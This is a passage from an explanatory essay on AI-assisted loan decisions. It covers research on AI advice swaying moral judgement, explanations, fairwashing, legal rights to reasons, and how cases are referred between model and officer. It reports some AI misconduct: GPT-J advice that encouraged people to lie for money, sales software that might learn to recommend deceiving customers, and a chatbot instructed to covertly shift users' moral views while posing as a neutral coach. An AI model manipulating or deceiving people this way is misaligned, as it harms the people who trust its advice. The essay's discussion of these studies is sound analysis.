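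It is even unclear which answers the researchers counted as conformity. They describe the scripted answers as deontological, meaning based on duties or rules, such as a rule against killing one person to save others. But the sample reason about preserving more lives is utilitarian, because it judges an act by its results, and they later say that the AI's reasons moved people in a utilitarian direction. They also say that the reference answers came from the control group, whose answers the AI was supposed to contradict. Taken literally, this means that people with the smallest distances from those answers conformed least. The researchers probably meant the distance from the AI's answers, which would fit the interviews, but the published description does not support that reading.

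The methods section refers to a choice between two options, but the appendix shows a scale from 1 to 5. The results presumably come from the scale, because an average distance could not exceed 1 if the two options were scored as 0 and 1.

Although a bank ran the experiment, the participants made no business decisions. The researchers also did not compare good reasons with bad ones, so they could not tell whether participants responded to the content of the reasons or just to the fact that the machine gave some.

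### Moral advice with and without an argument

A larger experiment found that arguments made no difference. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five others. Participants first read advice, written by ChatGPT in December 2022, that sacrificing one person for five was either right or wrong. Some saw ChatGPT's whole answer, and others saw only its conclusion. The researchers told half of the participants that the text came from ChatGPT and the rest that it came from a moral adviser.

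| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect in every row, and removing the argument did not significantly weaken that effect. For ChatGPT, the estimated influence was 11 points lower with an argument than without one. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25 points lower to 3 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with the large increase that the Sberbank researchers reported.

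The argument may still have made the advice seem more plausible. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 on average when it came with an argument and 3.49 when it did not. Krügel and colleagues think people followed the advice because it offered an easy way out of a difficult choice, and that they justified following it to themselves afterwards.

The two results could both be right. Krügel and colleagues' participants read one piece of advice about one dilemma, so they had little opportunity to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The Sberbank participants heard the AI give a dozen answers that most of them would have found objectionable. Without reasons, they could easily assume that it was malfunctioning, as some said in the interviews. Reasons might matter most when a machine repeatedly recommends things that seem wrong, but no experiment has tested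 this directly. The larger, preregistered experiment is the better evidence on whether an argument makes a single piece of advice more persuasive.

An earlier experiment by the same team tested whether people knew that the advice had influenced them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They used the bridge dilemma and a version in which a person can divert the tram onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. The advice affected judgements in both dilemmas, but 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it. A loan officer's statement that he decides independently of such advice is therefore poor evidence that he does.

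Advice still influenced people's moral judgements when they were told it came from ChatGPT. In the bridge dilemma, the share who approved of pushing differed by 55 percentage points between people advised for and against it by a "moral adviser", and by 38 points when the same advice was attributed to ChatGPT. The difference between these two effects just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so disclosure may have reduced the influence of the advice a little. In the other dilemma, disclosure made no detectable difference.

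These chatbots are old, and by the time of the 2025 paper ChatGPT's responses identified the tram dilemma and did not take a side. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people respond to advice than about what advice a current system would give. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as expert advice, but neither changed every kind of decision.

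### Advice to lie for money

People who judge a dilemma about a tram have nothing to gain from either answer, whereas a loan officer may have a bonus at stake. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether advice from a machine would make people lie for money. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each reported point was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a six, but the researchers paid only a randomly chosen 10% of participants.

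Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them lied. The others first read a short text encouraging them either to be honest or to report a high number. Some of the texts came from other participants and some from GPT-J, a language model the researchers had trained on the participants' texts.

| Advice | Written by AI | Written by people |
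|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |
| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |

The AI's dishonest advice more than doubled the amount by which the average exceeded an honest one, from 0.48 to 1.09. Its honest advice had no detectable effect. These results are for people who knew only that the text was equally likely to have come from a person or an AI. When the researchers told people that an AI had written the dishonest advice, the average was 4.61, so disclosure did not help.

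Participants also rated over-reporting as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 versus 28 on a 0–100 scale). This fits the idea that the advice gave people an excuse for something they already wanted to do. But Leib and colleagues did not test dishonest advice without reasons, so the experiment can't show that the reasons provided the excuse.

They describe how this could happen in business. Some firms use software that analyses recorded sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more. If deceiving customers increases sales, the software could learn to recommend it without anyone intending it. A salesperson on commission would then receive advice much like the dishonest texts in the experiment.

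### Managers and employees

Few experiments appear to have tested whether a machine's reasons improve the moral judgement of managers or employees. The ChatGPT and die-rolling studies recruited members of the public online, and the Sberbank researchers used a recruitment agency. The earlier studies of HR managers and fraud analysts involved professionals, but they measured understanding of a ranking and money lost to wrong decisions rather than moral judgement.

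Some of the research that does concern companies is about customers' opinions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers preferred an AI to a person for upholding existing moral rules. A company might use an AI in this role to check suppliers against a ban on forced labour. Consumers assumed that the AI had no ulterior motives. That may be a reason to accept an AI in the role, but it does not show that employees who work with one judge better. People lied more after reading GPT-J's advice, even though GPT-J had no ulterior motives either.

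### Scoring moral judgement without an answer key

Researchers often avoid measuring the quality of moral judgement because people disagree about the right answers. But people who disagree about whether to approve a loan may still agree about which facts should affect the decision. Most would say that the applicant's surname should make no difference, and that it matters whether she missed a payment because her employer paid her late or because she forgot. A lender can test whether its officers ignore the surname and take into account why she missed the payment.

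Suppose each officer sees 100 pairs of files that differ only in the surname and 100 pairs that differ only in the reason for the missed payment. The two versions of each file would have to come weeks apart, so that the officer would not recognise the second.

| Loan officer | Decisions that change with the surname | Decisions that change with the reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
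| Tosses a coin | about 50 | about 50 | about 0 |
| Responds to both | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Responds mainly to the reason | 5 | 60 | 55 |

An officer who refuses everyone gets a perfect score for ignoring surnames, so the test must change relevant facts as well as irrelevant ones. When a relevant fact changes, the decision must also move in the right direction. An officer who was harsher when the employer had paid late would be responding to a relevant fact in the wrong way. Krügel and colleagues apply the first half of this test to ChatGPT when they say that a reliable moral adviser must give the same advice on the same issue, however someone words the question.

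A loan officer who refuses most exceptions may be following the rules, worrying about the results, or taking the easy option. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites research that separates similar influences on moral judgements: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a preference for doing nothing. A lender could separate them by writing four versions of a file, varying whether the exception would help the applicant a lot or a little and whether the lender's policy allowed it. An officer who refused all four would be responding to neither the consequences nor the policy.

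Testing resistance to bad advice requires a similar pair of tests. The lender could attach a good reason to some recommendations, such as bank statements showing that the applicant's wages arrived nine days late, and a useless reason to others, such as the day of the week she applied. An officer with good judgement would respond more to the good reasons.

People also change their minds without advice from a machine. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about who should receive a donated kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in their judgements, some because they wanted more information about the patients. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that reconsiders its decisions without new advice. It should also let officers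 ask for missing information, which may be the best response to an incomplete file.

Finally, researchers can ask officers to write down their reasons and have other people rate them. Good reasons would use relevant facts from the file and answer the best objection. The raters should not know whether an officer saw an explanation or approved the loan, because they might give higher marks to decisions they agreed with. Raters' values can still affect the scores. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* when they prepared advice based on different values. They had 42 people identify the value behind each text, and required accuracy to differ by no more than 5% between people who shared the value and people who did not. A lender could likewise compare ratings from people with different views on lending.

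Blind rating has another weakness. An officer who has just read a well-written justification from the machine can copy it, and the raters would then be scoring the machine's reasons instead of his. It would be better to rate reasons that he writes later, on new files, without help. If those improve, he has probably learned from the machine's justifications.

### Formats that prompt reflection

In the Sberbank and ChatGPT experiments, people received the advice before they gave their own judgement. A lender could instead have the officer record a decision before seeing the advice, as researchers often do when they measure reliance. The officer would then have evidence of what he originally thought, which Krügel and colleagues' participants lacked when they claimed that the advice had not affected them.

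People who decide before hearing a machine's reasons may still abandon a good decision. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a language model argued against it. The study had no group that heard counterarguments from a person, so it does not show that the model was more persuasive than a person would be. Some of the reversals may have been improvements.

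Another option is to give the officer evidence for and against each choice. The screen might show the applicant's high debts and missed payment on one side, and her late wages and earlier record of paying on time on the other. Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should ideally give arguments on both sides of a moral question, but they did not test this.

There is some evidence that people would welcome an AI adviser that shares their values but recommends a different choice. Park and colleagues showed 121 people three AI advisers' responses to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. The researchers used a questionnaire to estimate which values each person put first. The first adviser recommended the choice those values favoured, but for different reasons. The second appealed to the person's values but recommended the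 opposite choice, and the third appealed to those values and recommended the choice they favoured. When people chose an adviser to consult, they picked the second 40% of the time. Random choice would give 33%, so the preference was real but modest, and it weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks.

Participants in that experiment chose advisers and did not make the decisions themselves, so the experiment does not show that hearing the other side improves judgement. It does suggest framing the opposing case around what the reader already cares about. An officer who wants to protect borrowers from debt might take more notice of "refusing her may push her towards a more expensive lender" than of an argument about the bank's market share.

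Showing two reasons for and two against can make an easy case look evenly balanced, and whoever selects the reasons can still steer the decision. The lender would have to select reasons by the same rules in every file, and leave a side empty when it had no sensible reason to list.

Questions can steer people, even though they may look more neutral than arguments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while pushing people's ratings of immoral events in a direction it did not disclose. They told it to raise ratings below the midpoint and lower those above it, partly by asking questions. A chatbot that asked an officer only "Who might lose money if you approve this?" would be advising the officer to refuse.

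Raees and Papangelis's review found that making people think harder tended to improve appropriate reliance, but whether it improves moral judgement is still an open question. A lender could start to test this by randomly assigning officers to see the recommendation first, decide first, or read the evidence on both sides, then giving them all the same paired files. It should also record how long each format takes, because an officer with three minutes per file may write down the first decision that comes to mind to reach the next screen.

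## Responsibility and the legal duty to explain

A participant in an experiment loses little by disagreeing with a model, but a loan officer may have to defend the disagreement to his manager. The officer can file an explanation as a ready-made reason for his decision, and the lender can use it as evidence that he understood what he signed. American and European laws give rejected applicants rights to reasons, but those rights do not require lenders to show that explanations improve their officers' judgement.

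### What the officer is judged on

Suppose a lender reviews every default and asks the officer to account for any loan he approved against the model's recommendation. The table shows what his manager would see after the model recommends a refusal.

| Officer's decision | If the applicant would repay | If the applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Overrides and lends | A repaid loan, which nobody reviews | A default in his name |

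The officer may be reprimanded if an exception turns out badly, and he gets no credit if it turns out well. When an explanation lists high debts and a missed payment, he can use it to justify a refusal instead of writing his own reason. The reason only has to be one a reviewer would accept, even if it is not a good one. He would have more incentive to look for exceptions if the lender reviewed a sample of refusals as carefully as it reviewed defaults.

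*Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pazdera, 2026) describes a similar problem at higher levels of the company. Managers come to rely on the model's output, and technical teams treat ethical problems as technical ones. Directors remain legally responsible for overseeing risk, but often don't know enough about the systems to supervise them. Pazdera argues that many companies respond by producing more documentation, and that a firm may justify a decision by pointing to its policy or the model's design without asking whether the decision was fair to the person affected. The argument is conceptual, and the paper offers no data on how many firms behave this way.

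### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish (2019), *Moral Crumple Zones*, the human operator absorbs the blame. According to a summary by EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers in industry, this protects the technological system at the operator's expense. The operator can end up in this role by accident or by design.

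Elish's historical cases come from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. People kept focusing on human responsibility even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how a misleading display can contribute to operator error. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a relief valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the unlit light to mean that it had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, although it also criticised their training and the design of the control room.

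An unfaithful explanation puts a loan officer in a similar position. Suppose his screen lists an applicant's debts and missed payment, but her postcode also raised her risk score. If she later complains of discrimination, the lender can point out that he read the reasons and signed the refusal. He could not have discovered the postcode's role from his screen, but the explanation makes it look as if he understood the model. Without an explanation, it would at least be obvious that he was relying on a score he could not check.

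This doesn't excuse everything an officer does. He has more time than a pilot in an emergency, and he can call the applicant. If her bank statements contradicted a debt figure in the model's file, he could reasonably share the blame for missing it. The lender should hold him responsible for what he could have found out and had the authority to change.

Explanations can also shift responsibility to the applicant. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explainability does not settle who is responsible for an algorithm's decisions. A system that explains itself may look like a blameworthy agent, which draws attention away from the company that developed it. People subject to its decisions may also seem to have more control than they do, and be blamed as a result.

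A counterfactual such as "with a typical debt ratio, you would have got the loan" could have this effect. It is true of the applicant in the opening example, but it implies that her debts have to change, even though the lender chose the 20% cut-off and could have offered her a smaller loan. If rent takes most of her income, she knows what would help but can't do it. If she can pay down her debts and the lender keeps the same rule, the counterfactual gives her some control. Lima and colleagues make a philosophical case and do not measure how often explanations shift blame.

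### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

A firm may be able to hide an unfair model just by choosing its explanation carefully. Ulrich Aïvodji and his co-authors called this "fairwashing" in a 2019 paper, which showed that a computer could search many simple surrogates of a biased model and find one that matched most of the model's decisions but looked fairer. The table gives an invented example with 100 applicants of each sex.

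| | Men approved | Women approved | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 60 | 40 | – |
| Surrogate A | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Surrogate B | 70 | 30 | 90% |

Surrogate A refuses ten men whom the model approves and approves ten women whom the model refuses. Surrogate B makes the opposite changes. Each therefore differs from the model on 20 of the 200 applicants. However, a lender that published A would appear to satisfy demographic parity. Counting the model's own approvals of men and women would expose the trick, but reporting the agreement rate separately for each group would not, because it is 90% for both.

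The research that Popoola and Sheppard surveyed involved tampering with the model, but a firm can fairwash without doing that, and perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. Explanation methods often disagree, and a manager who has to choose between their explanations may prefer the one that causes the fewest complaints. Staff would probably accept it, judging by the fairness ratings in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment. These results show that fairwashing is possible and could persuade people, but not how often firms do it.

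### What a written reason makes possible

A written reason at least gives an applicant or auditor something to check, as an Austrian case illustrates. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit company told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

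The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the assessment sent to the phone company had led to a refusal. It could see the contradiction only because the credit company had put an explanation in writing. Despite that explanation, CK's case was still unresolved more than five years after an Austrian court ruled, in October 2019, that the credit company had not told her enough. The city authorities declined to enforce that ruling, and the CJEU's judgment in February 2025 sent the case back to Vienna.

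Records are more useful to an auditor who can compare many files. Suppose 100 women and 100 men who have each missed one payment apply to a lender, which refuses 80 of the women and 50 of the men, citing the missed payment each time. The reason may be true in every file, but it does not explain why more women were refused. The auditor would still need to check whether the women also had higher debts.

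An auditor who read the reasons one file at a time could easily miss this, as Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiment showed. The firm therefore needs to keep the inputs, score, recommendation and final decision as well as the reasons.

A lender may also need data it does not normally hold, such as applicants' race. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows firms that use AI systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For example, firms must be unable to detect and correct the bias using other data, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

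There is little direct evidence for or against keeping records. The Austrian dispute is a single case, and the papers by Pazdera and by Lima and colleagues do not compare appeals with and without recorded reasons. A lender could make that comparison by counting how many appeals succeed before and after it starts giving fuller reasons, though it would have to check that its lending policy had not changed.

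### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

If the applicant lived in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to notify her of the decision. The lender must state the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards. "Debts too high in relation to income" and "recent missed payment" would be suitable reasons.

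The lender has to give these reasons even if another company built the model. It does not have to say how many points each one added or what she should change. The official commentary on Regulation B says that reasons based on a credit scoring system must be factors the system actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

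An attribution fits this requirement fairly well because it ranks the inputs, but some versions would break the rules. Conditional Shapley values can assign part of a score to an input the model never used, which the lender could not give as a reason. A counterfactual limited to changes the applicant can make would leave out her missed payment, even though it was one of the reasons.

The commentary lets the lender choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. This choice of baseline, which also affects Shapley values, can change the order of the reasons, as in this invented scorecard.

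| Characteristic | Her points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Payment record | 15 | 40 | 35 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 30 points short on debt and 25 on her payment record, so debt comes first. Compared with people who just passed, she is 10 points short on debt and 20 on her payment record, so her payment record comes first. The order makes little difference when the notice lists both. But with 27 characteristics, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons she sees.

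The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for consumer lending, applied these rules to complicated models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it was not the real one. This matters for models that use unusual data. If a lender refused someone because of her shopping habits, for example, "insufficient income" would be a false reason.

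Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn at the same time. The withdrawal removed the regulator's account of how the rules apply to complicated models, but it did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an American advocacy group, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

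### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what this meant for CK. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. He also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check her result.

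The CJEU, however, held that CK was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, no matter how complicated the model was. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used.

The court treated the explanation as a way for people to use their GDPR rights to contest automated decisions and give their point of view, which they cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons. The court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

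For the loan applicant, the lender could write: "We used your debt ratio and your payment record. With a typical debt ratio, your estimated risk would have been 14%, and without the missed payment it would have been 16%. We lend at 20% or below." The first sentence is necessary because she could not learn from a counterfactual about her debts alone that the model had also used her payment record. The judgment does not cover feature attributions. An attribution such as "Your debts added 9 points" might count as an intelligible explanation, but she could not tell from it how far paying down her debts would lower her risk.

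She may not have this right, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those "based solely on automated processing", and a loan officer signed her refusal. But the CJEU interpreted these words broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another firm "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. If the lender bought its scores from an agency and nearly always followed them, the applicant could ask the agency for an explanation, as CK did.

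The lender in the example calculates its own scores. If the officer signed whatever the model recommended, the applicant would have a strong argument that her refusal was automated. If he read her bank statements and sometimes overrode the model, the lender could argue that the refusal was not automated. An applicant whose case a person reviewed carefully might therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation of the score.

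Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other customers' data. The CJEU held that a company that objects on these grounds must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

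The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. The changes were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* was published. That article describes separate amendments to the AI Act, which took effect in July 2026.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. It applies when a firm takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade body. A loan applicant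 would therefore still have this right if a loan officer signed off on the decision.

The duty falls on the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The lender would have to explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken" (Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). An attribution or a counterfactual would cover only part of this, because the lender would also have to say what the officer did. For example, it could tell the applicant that the model estimated her risk at 26%, that its policy was to refuse anyone above 20%, and that the officer considered her late wages but did not make an exception.

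Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* summarises the exceptions, one of which is that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. An applicant whose refusal was fully automated would therefore normally rely on the GDPR instead. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A lender that wrote only "an AI system assisted our decision, which was based on affordability" would give the applicant little to challenge.

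It is doubtful whether she could use Article 86 yet, although on dates alone the right already applies. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows.

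However, the Omnibus also amended Article 111, which covers older systems. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to the firm operating it only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this would exempt any credit model a lender uses today from Article 86 until at least December 2027, and for longer if the lender does not significantly change its design. The regulation does not discuss the effect on Article 86, so a court could interpret Article 111 differently. An applicant refused a loan in 2026 may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86's right to an explanation.

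Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reported criticism of this gap before the amendment became law. A lender would lose the exemption when it rebuilt its scorecard, if the rebuild counted as a significant change, so it would have a reason to keep an old model longer.

A separate rule requires firms that use high-risk systems to tell people when these systems make or help make decisions about them. This rule is among those with a later start date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

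### Proof that the explanation is true

A lender can have a duty to give an applicant the real reasons without having to prove that they are real. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, so a lender that invented a plausible explanation would breach either rule. But neither rule sets a test that an explanation method must pass before a lender can use it.

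The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the company had used the reasons it gave, because it worried that companies could otherwise give false explanations without anyone noticing. The CJEU said that CK had a separate right to check her personal data, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the assessment it disclosed to her differed from the one that led to her refusal. It did not say that every explanation must include enough detail for the person to test it against the model.

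The CFPB came closer to asking for such a test in a footnote to its 2022 circular. It said that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders using them must be able to validate their accuracy, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. The footnote lapsed with the rest of the circular in 2025. A lender still has a practical reason to follow the advice, because it cannot be confident that its notices give the principal reasons if it has never tested how it selects them.

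The CJEU's judgment allows a company to use a complicated model as long as it can explain how it used a person's data, although two people interviewed by Evite and colleagues thought European supervisors ban black boxes.

A lender can check a counterfactual by rerunning the model, but it should use the version that scored the applicant, so it needs to keep old versions. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. A lender that rebuilt its model every two years would have replaced it twice in that time.

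None of these rights to reasons requires a lender to show that explanations improve its loan officers' decisions. The closest requirement is in a separate provision of the AI Act on staff training, which originally required firms to ensure that staff who worked with AI systems knew enough about them. Since the Omnibus, firms must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A lender could run a course for its officers and never test whether they then caught more of the model's mistakes.

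## Dividing decisions between the model and the person

A lender could let the model decide routine applications and involve loan officers only where they are likely to help. Several published frameworks are presented as ways to balance a model's efficiency with a person's judgement through this kind of arrangement. Dividing the work can reduce mistakes, but someone has to decide how much each mistake matters, and a framework can easily make that decision hard to notice by expressing it as a number.

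### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule is to refer a case to a person when

(model's expected error − person's expected error) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

The expected error for a given kind of case is the probability of getting such a case wrong. Suppose an error costs the lender £2,000 and a review costs £40 in an officer's time. Since 40 / 2,000 = 0.02, a referral is worthwhile only if the officer's error rate is more than two percentage points below the model's. If the model is wrong about 12% of applicants with one missed payment and officers are wrong about 11%, a £40 review reduces losses from errors by only £20 on average, so the lender should leave these applicants to the model.

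This calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant. If a mistake also does her £6,000 of harm, its total cost rises to £8,000 and the threshold falls to half a percentage point. The same review is now worth £80, so the lender should refer her, even though the model and the officer are no more accurate than before.

A single cost per error is also too crude, because wrongful refusals and bad approvals do different damage. Suppose that, in every 100 files, officers make three fewer wrongful refusals than the model but one more bad approval. If a wrongful refusal costs the lender £500 in lost profit and a bad approval costs £2,000, using officers loses the lender £500 before it has paid for their time. Counting a further £6,000 of harm for each wrongful refusal turns that loss into a gain of £17,500, or £175 per file.

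The rule does not determine the £6,000. A lender could estimate part of it, such as the extra interest the applicant would pay elsewhere, but would still have to decide whether to count her distress or the business she could not start. A low figure also saves the lender money on reviews. Whoever sets the cost is making a moral decision, and so is a data scientist who leaves harm to applicants out of the formula.

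The person reviewing the case may weigh the consequences of a decision differently. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright thinks is consistent with the recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. A loan officer who expects blame for defaults but not for refusals will similarly weigh the consequences for himself, whatever figure the lender put in its formula.

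The rule also works only when someone can count the errors. Repayment records cannot show whether the model or a person is better at deciding if late wages excuse a missed payment, so a rule built on those records will never refer a case to a person because it calls for that judgement.

### Duties without a price

British law does not let a lender weigh the use of an applicant's sex against the accuracy it adds to a model. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unequal Uncertainty* that direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and that the Equality Act 2010 allows almost no justification for it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A firm can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

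The ban on direct discrimination sets a limit on what a lender may do, while the law on indirect discrimination allows trade-offs. The lender should reject any model that breaks a limit before comparing the drawbacks of the others. Referring some cases to an officer would not make it acceptable for the model to use sex in deciding the rest.

### Referral by uncertainty

The simplest way to divide the work is to refer the cases the model is least sure about. Researchers call this selective abstention when the system withholds the model's prediction and the person decides without it. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for an estimated risk p is

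H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the model puts the risk at 0% or 100%, and 1 when it puts the risk at 50%. The lender needs only an entropy threshold above which it refers cases to an officer, and well-calibrated estimates, meaning that about 26% of applicants with a score of 26% default. The method is easier to apply because it doesn't require the officers' error rate, but that rate is half of the comparison in the basic rule.

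Referring cases by entropy can also select the wrong ones. A lender that referred every applicant with an entropy above 0.9 would review those with risks between about 32% and 68%. The applicant in the opening example has a 26% risk, close to the lender's 20% cut-off, but her entropy is 0.83, so she would get no review. The lender would review an applicant with a 50% risk, even though lending to him would lose it five times as much on average as lending to her. It would do better to refer applicants near its cut-off.

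People are not necessarily better than models at the cases that are hard for models. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car loans. People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady. Overall, the algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than people's loans. If, for example, a model gets 30% of difficult cases wrong and loan officers get 35% wrong, referring those cases to officers increases both errors and costs.

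A model's high-confidence predictions can also be unfair. Suppose a lender's records lead its model to penalise graduates of a women's college, and the model gives one graduate an 80% risk of default. The entropy is 0.72, which is too low to trigger a review of her case. Entropy depends on the model's own estimate, and a systematic error in that estimate need not raise the entropy.

A model can also be more uncertain about some groups than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain usually improves its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The table uses invented figures to show how this can happen.

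| | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model's accuracy if it decides every case | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Applicants it is confident about | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Accuracy on those applicants | 95% | 75% | 94% |

Average accuracy, shown in the last column, rises by five points, but a manager who looked only at that column would miss the gap between the groups doubling from 10 points to 20. The gap grows because many of the model's mistakes about the minority group are confident ones. According to the paper, abstention can still work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it starts abstaining.

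The lender in the table also refers 60% of the minority group and 11% of the majority. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could happen in real lending, because under-represented groups often have incomplete or noisy credit histories. Referred applications would take longer, and the outcome would depend more on which officer picked up the file. In their view, British courts could treat this as indirect discrimination. The lender would then have to show that abstention was necessary when it could instead have recalibrated the model or set different thresholds for different groups. Their argument is a legal one, and they did not measure how often any lender refers each group.

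### Learned referral

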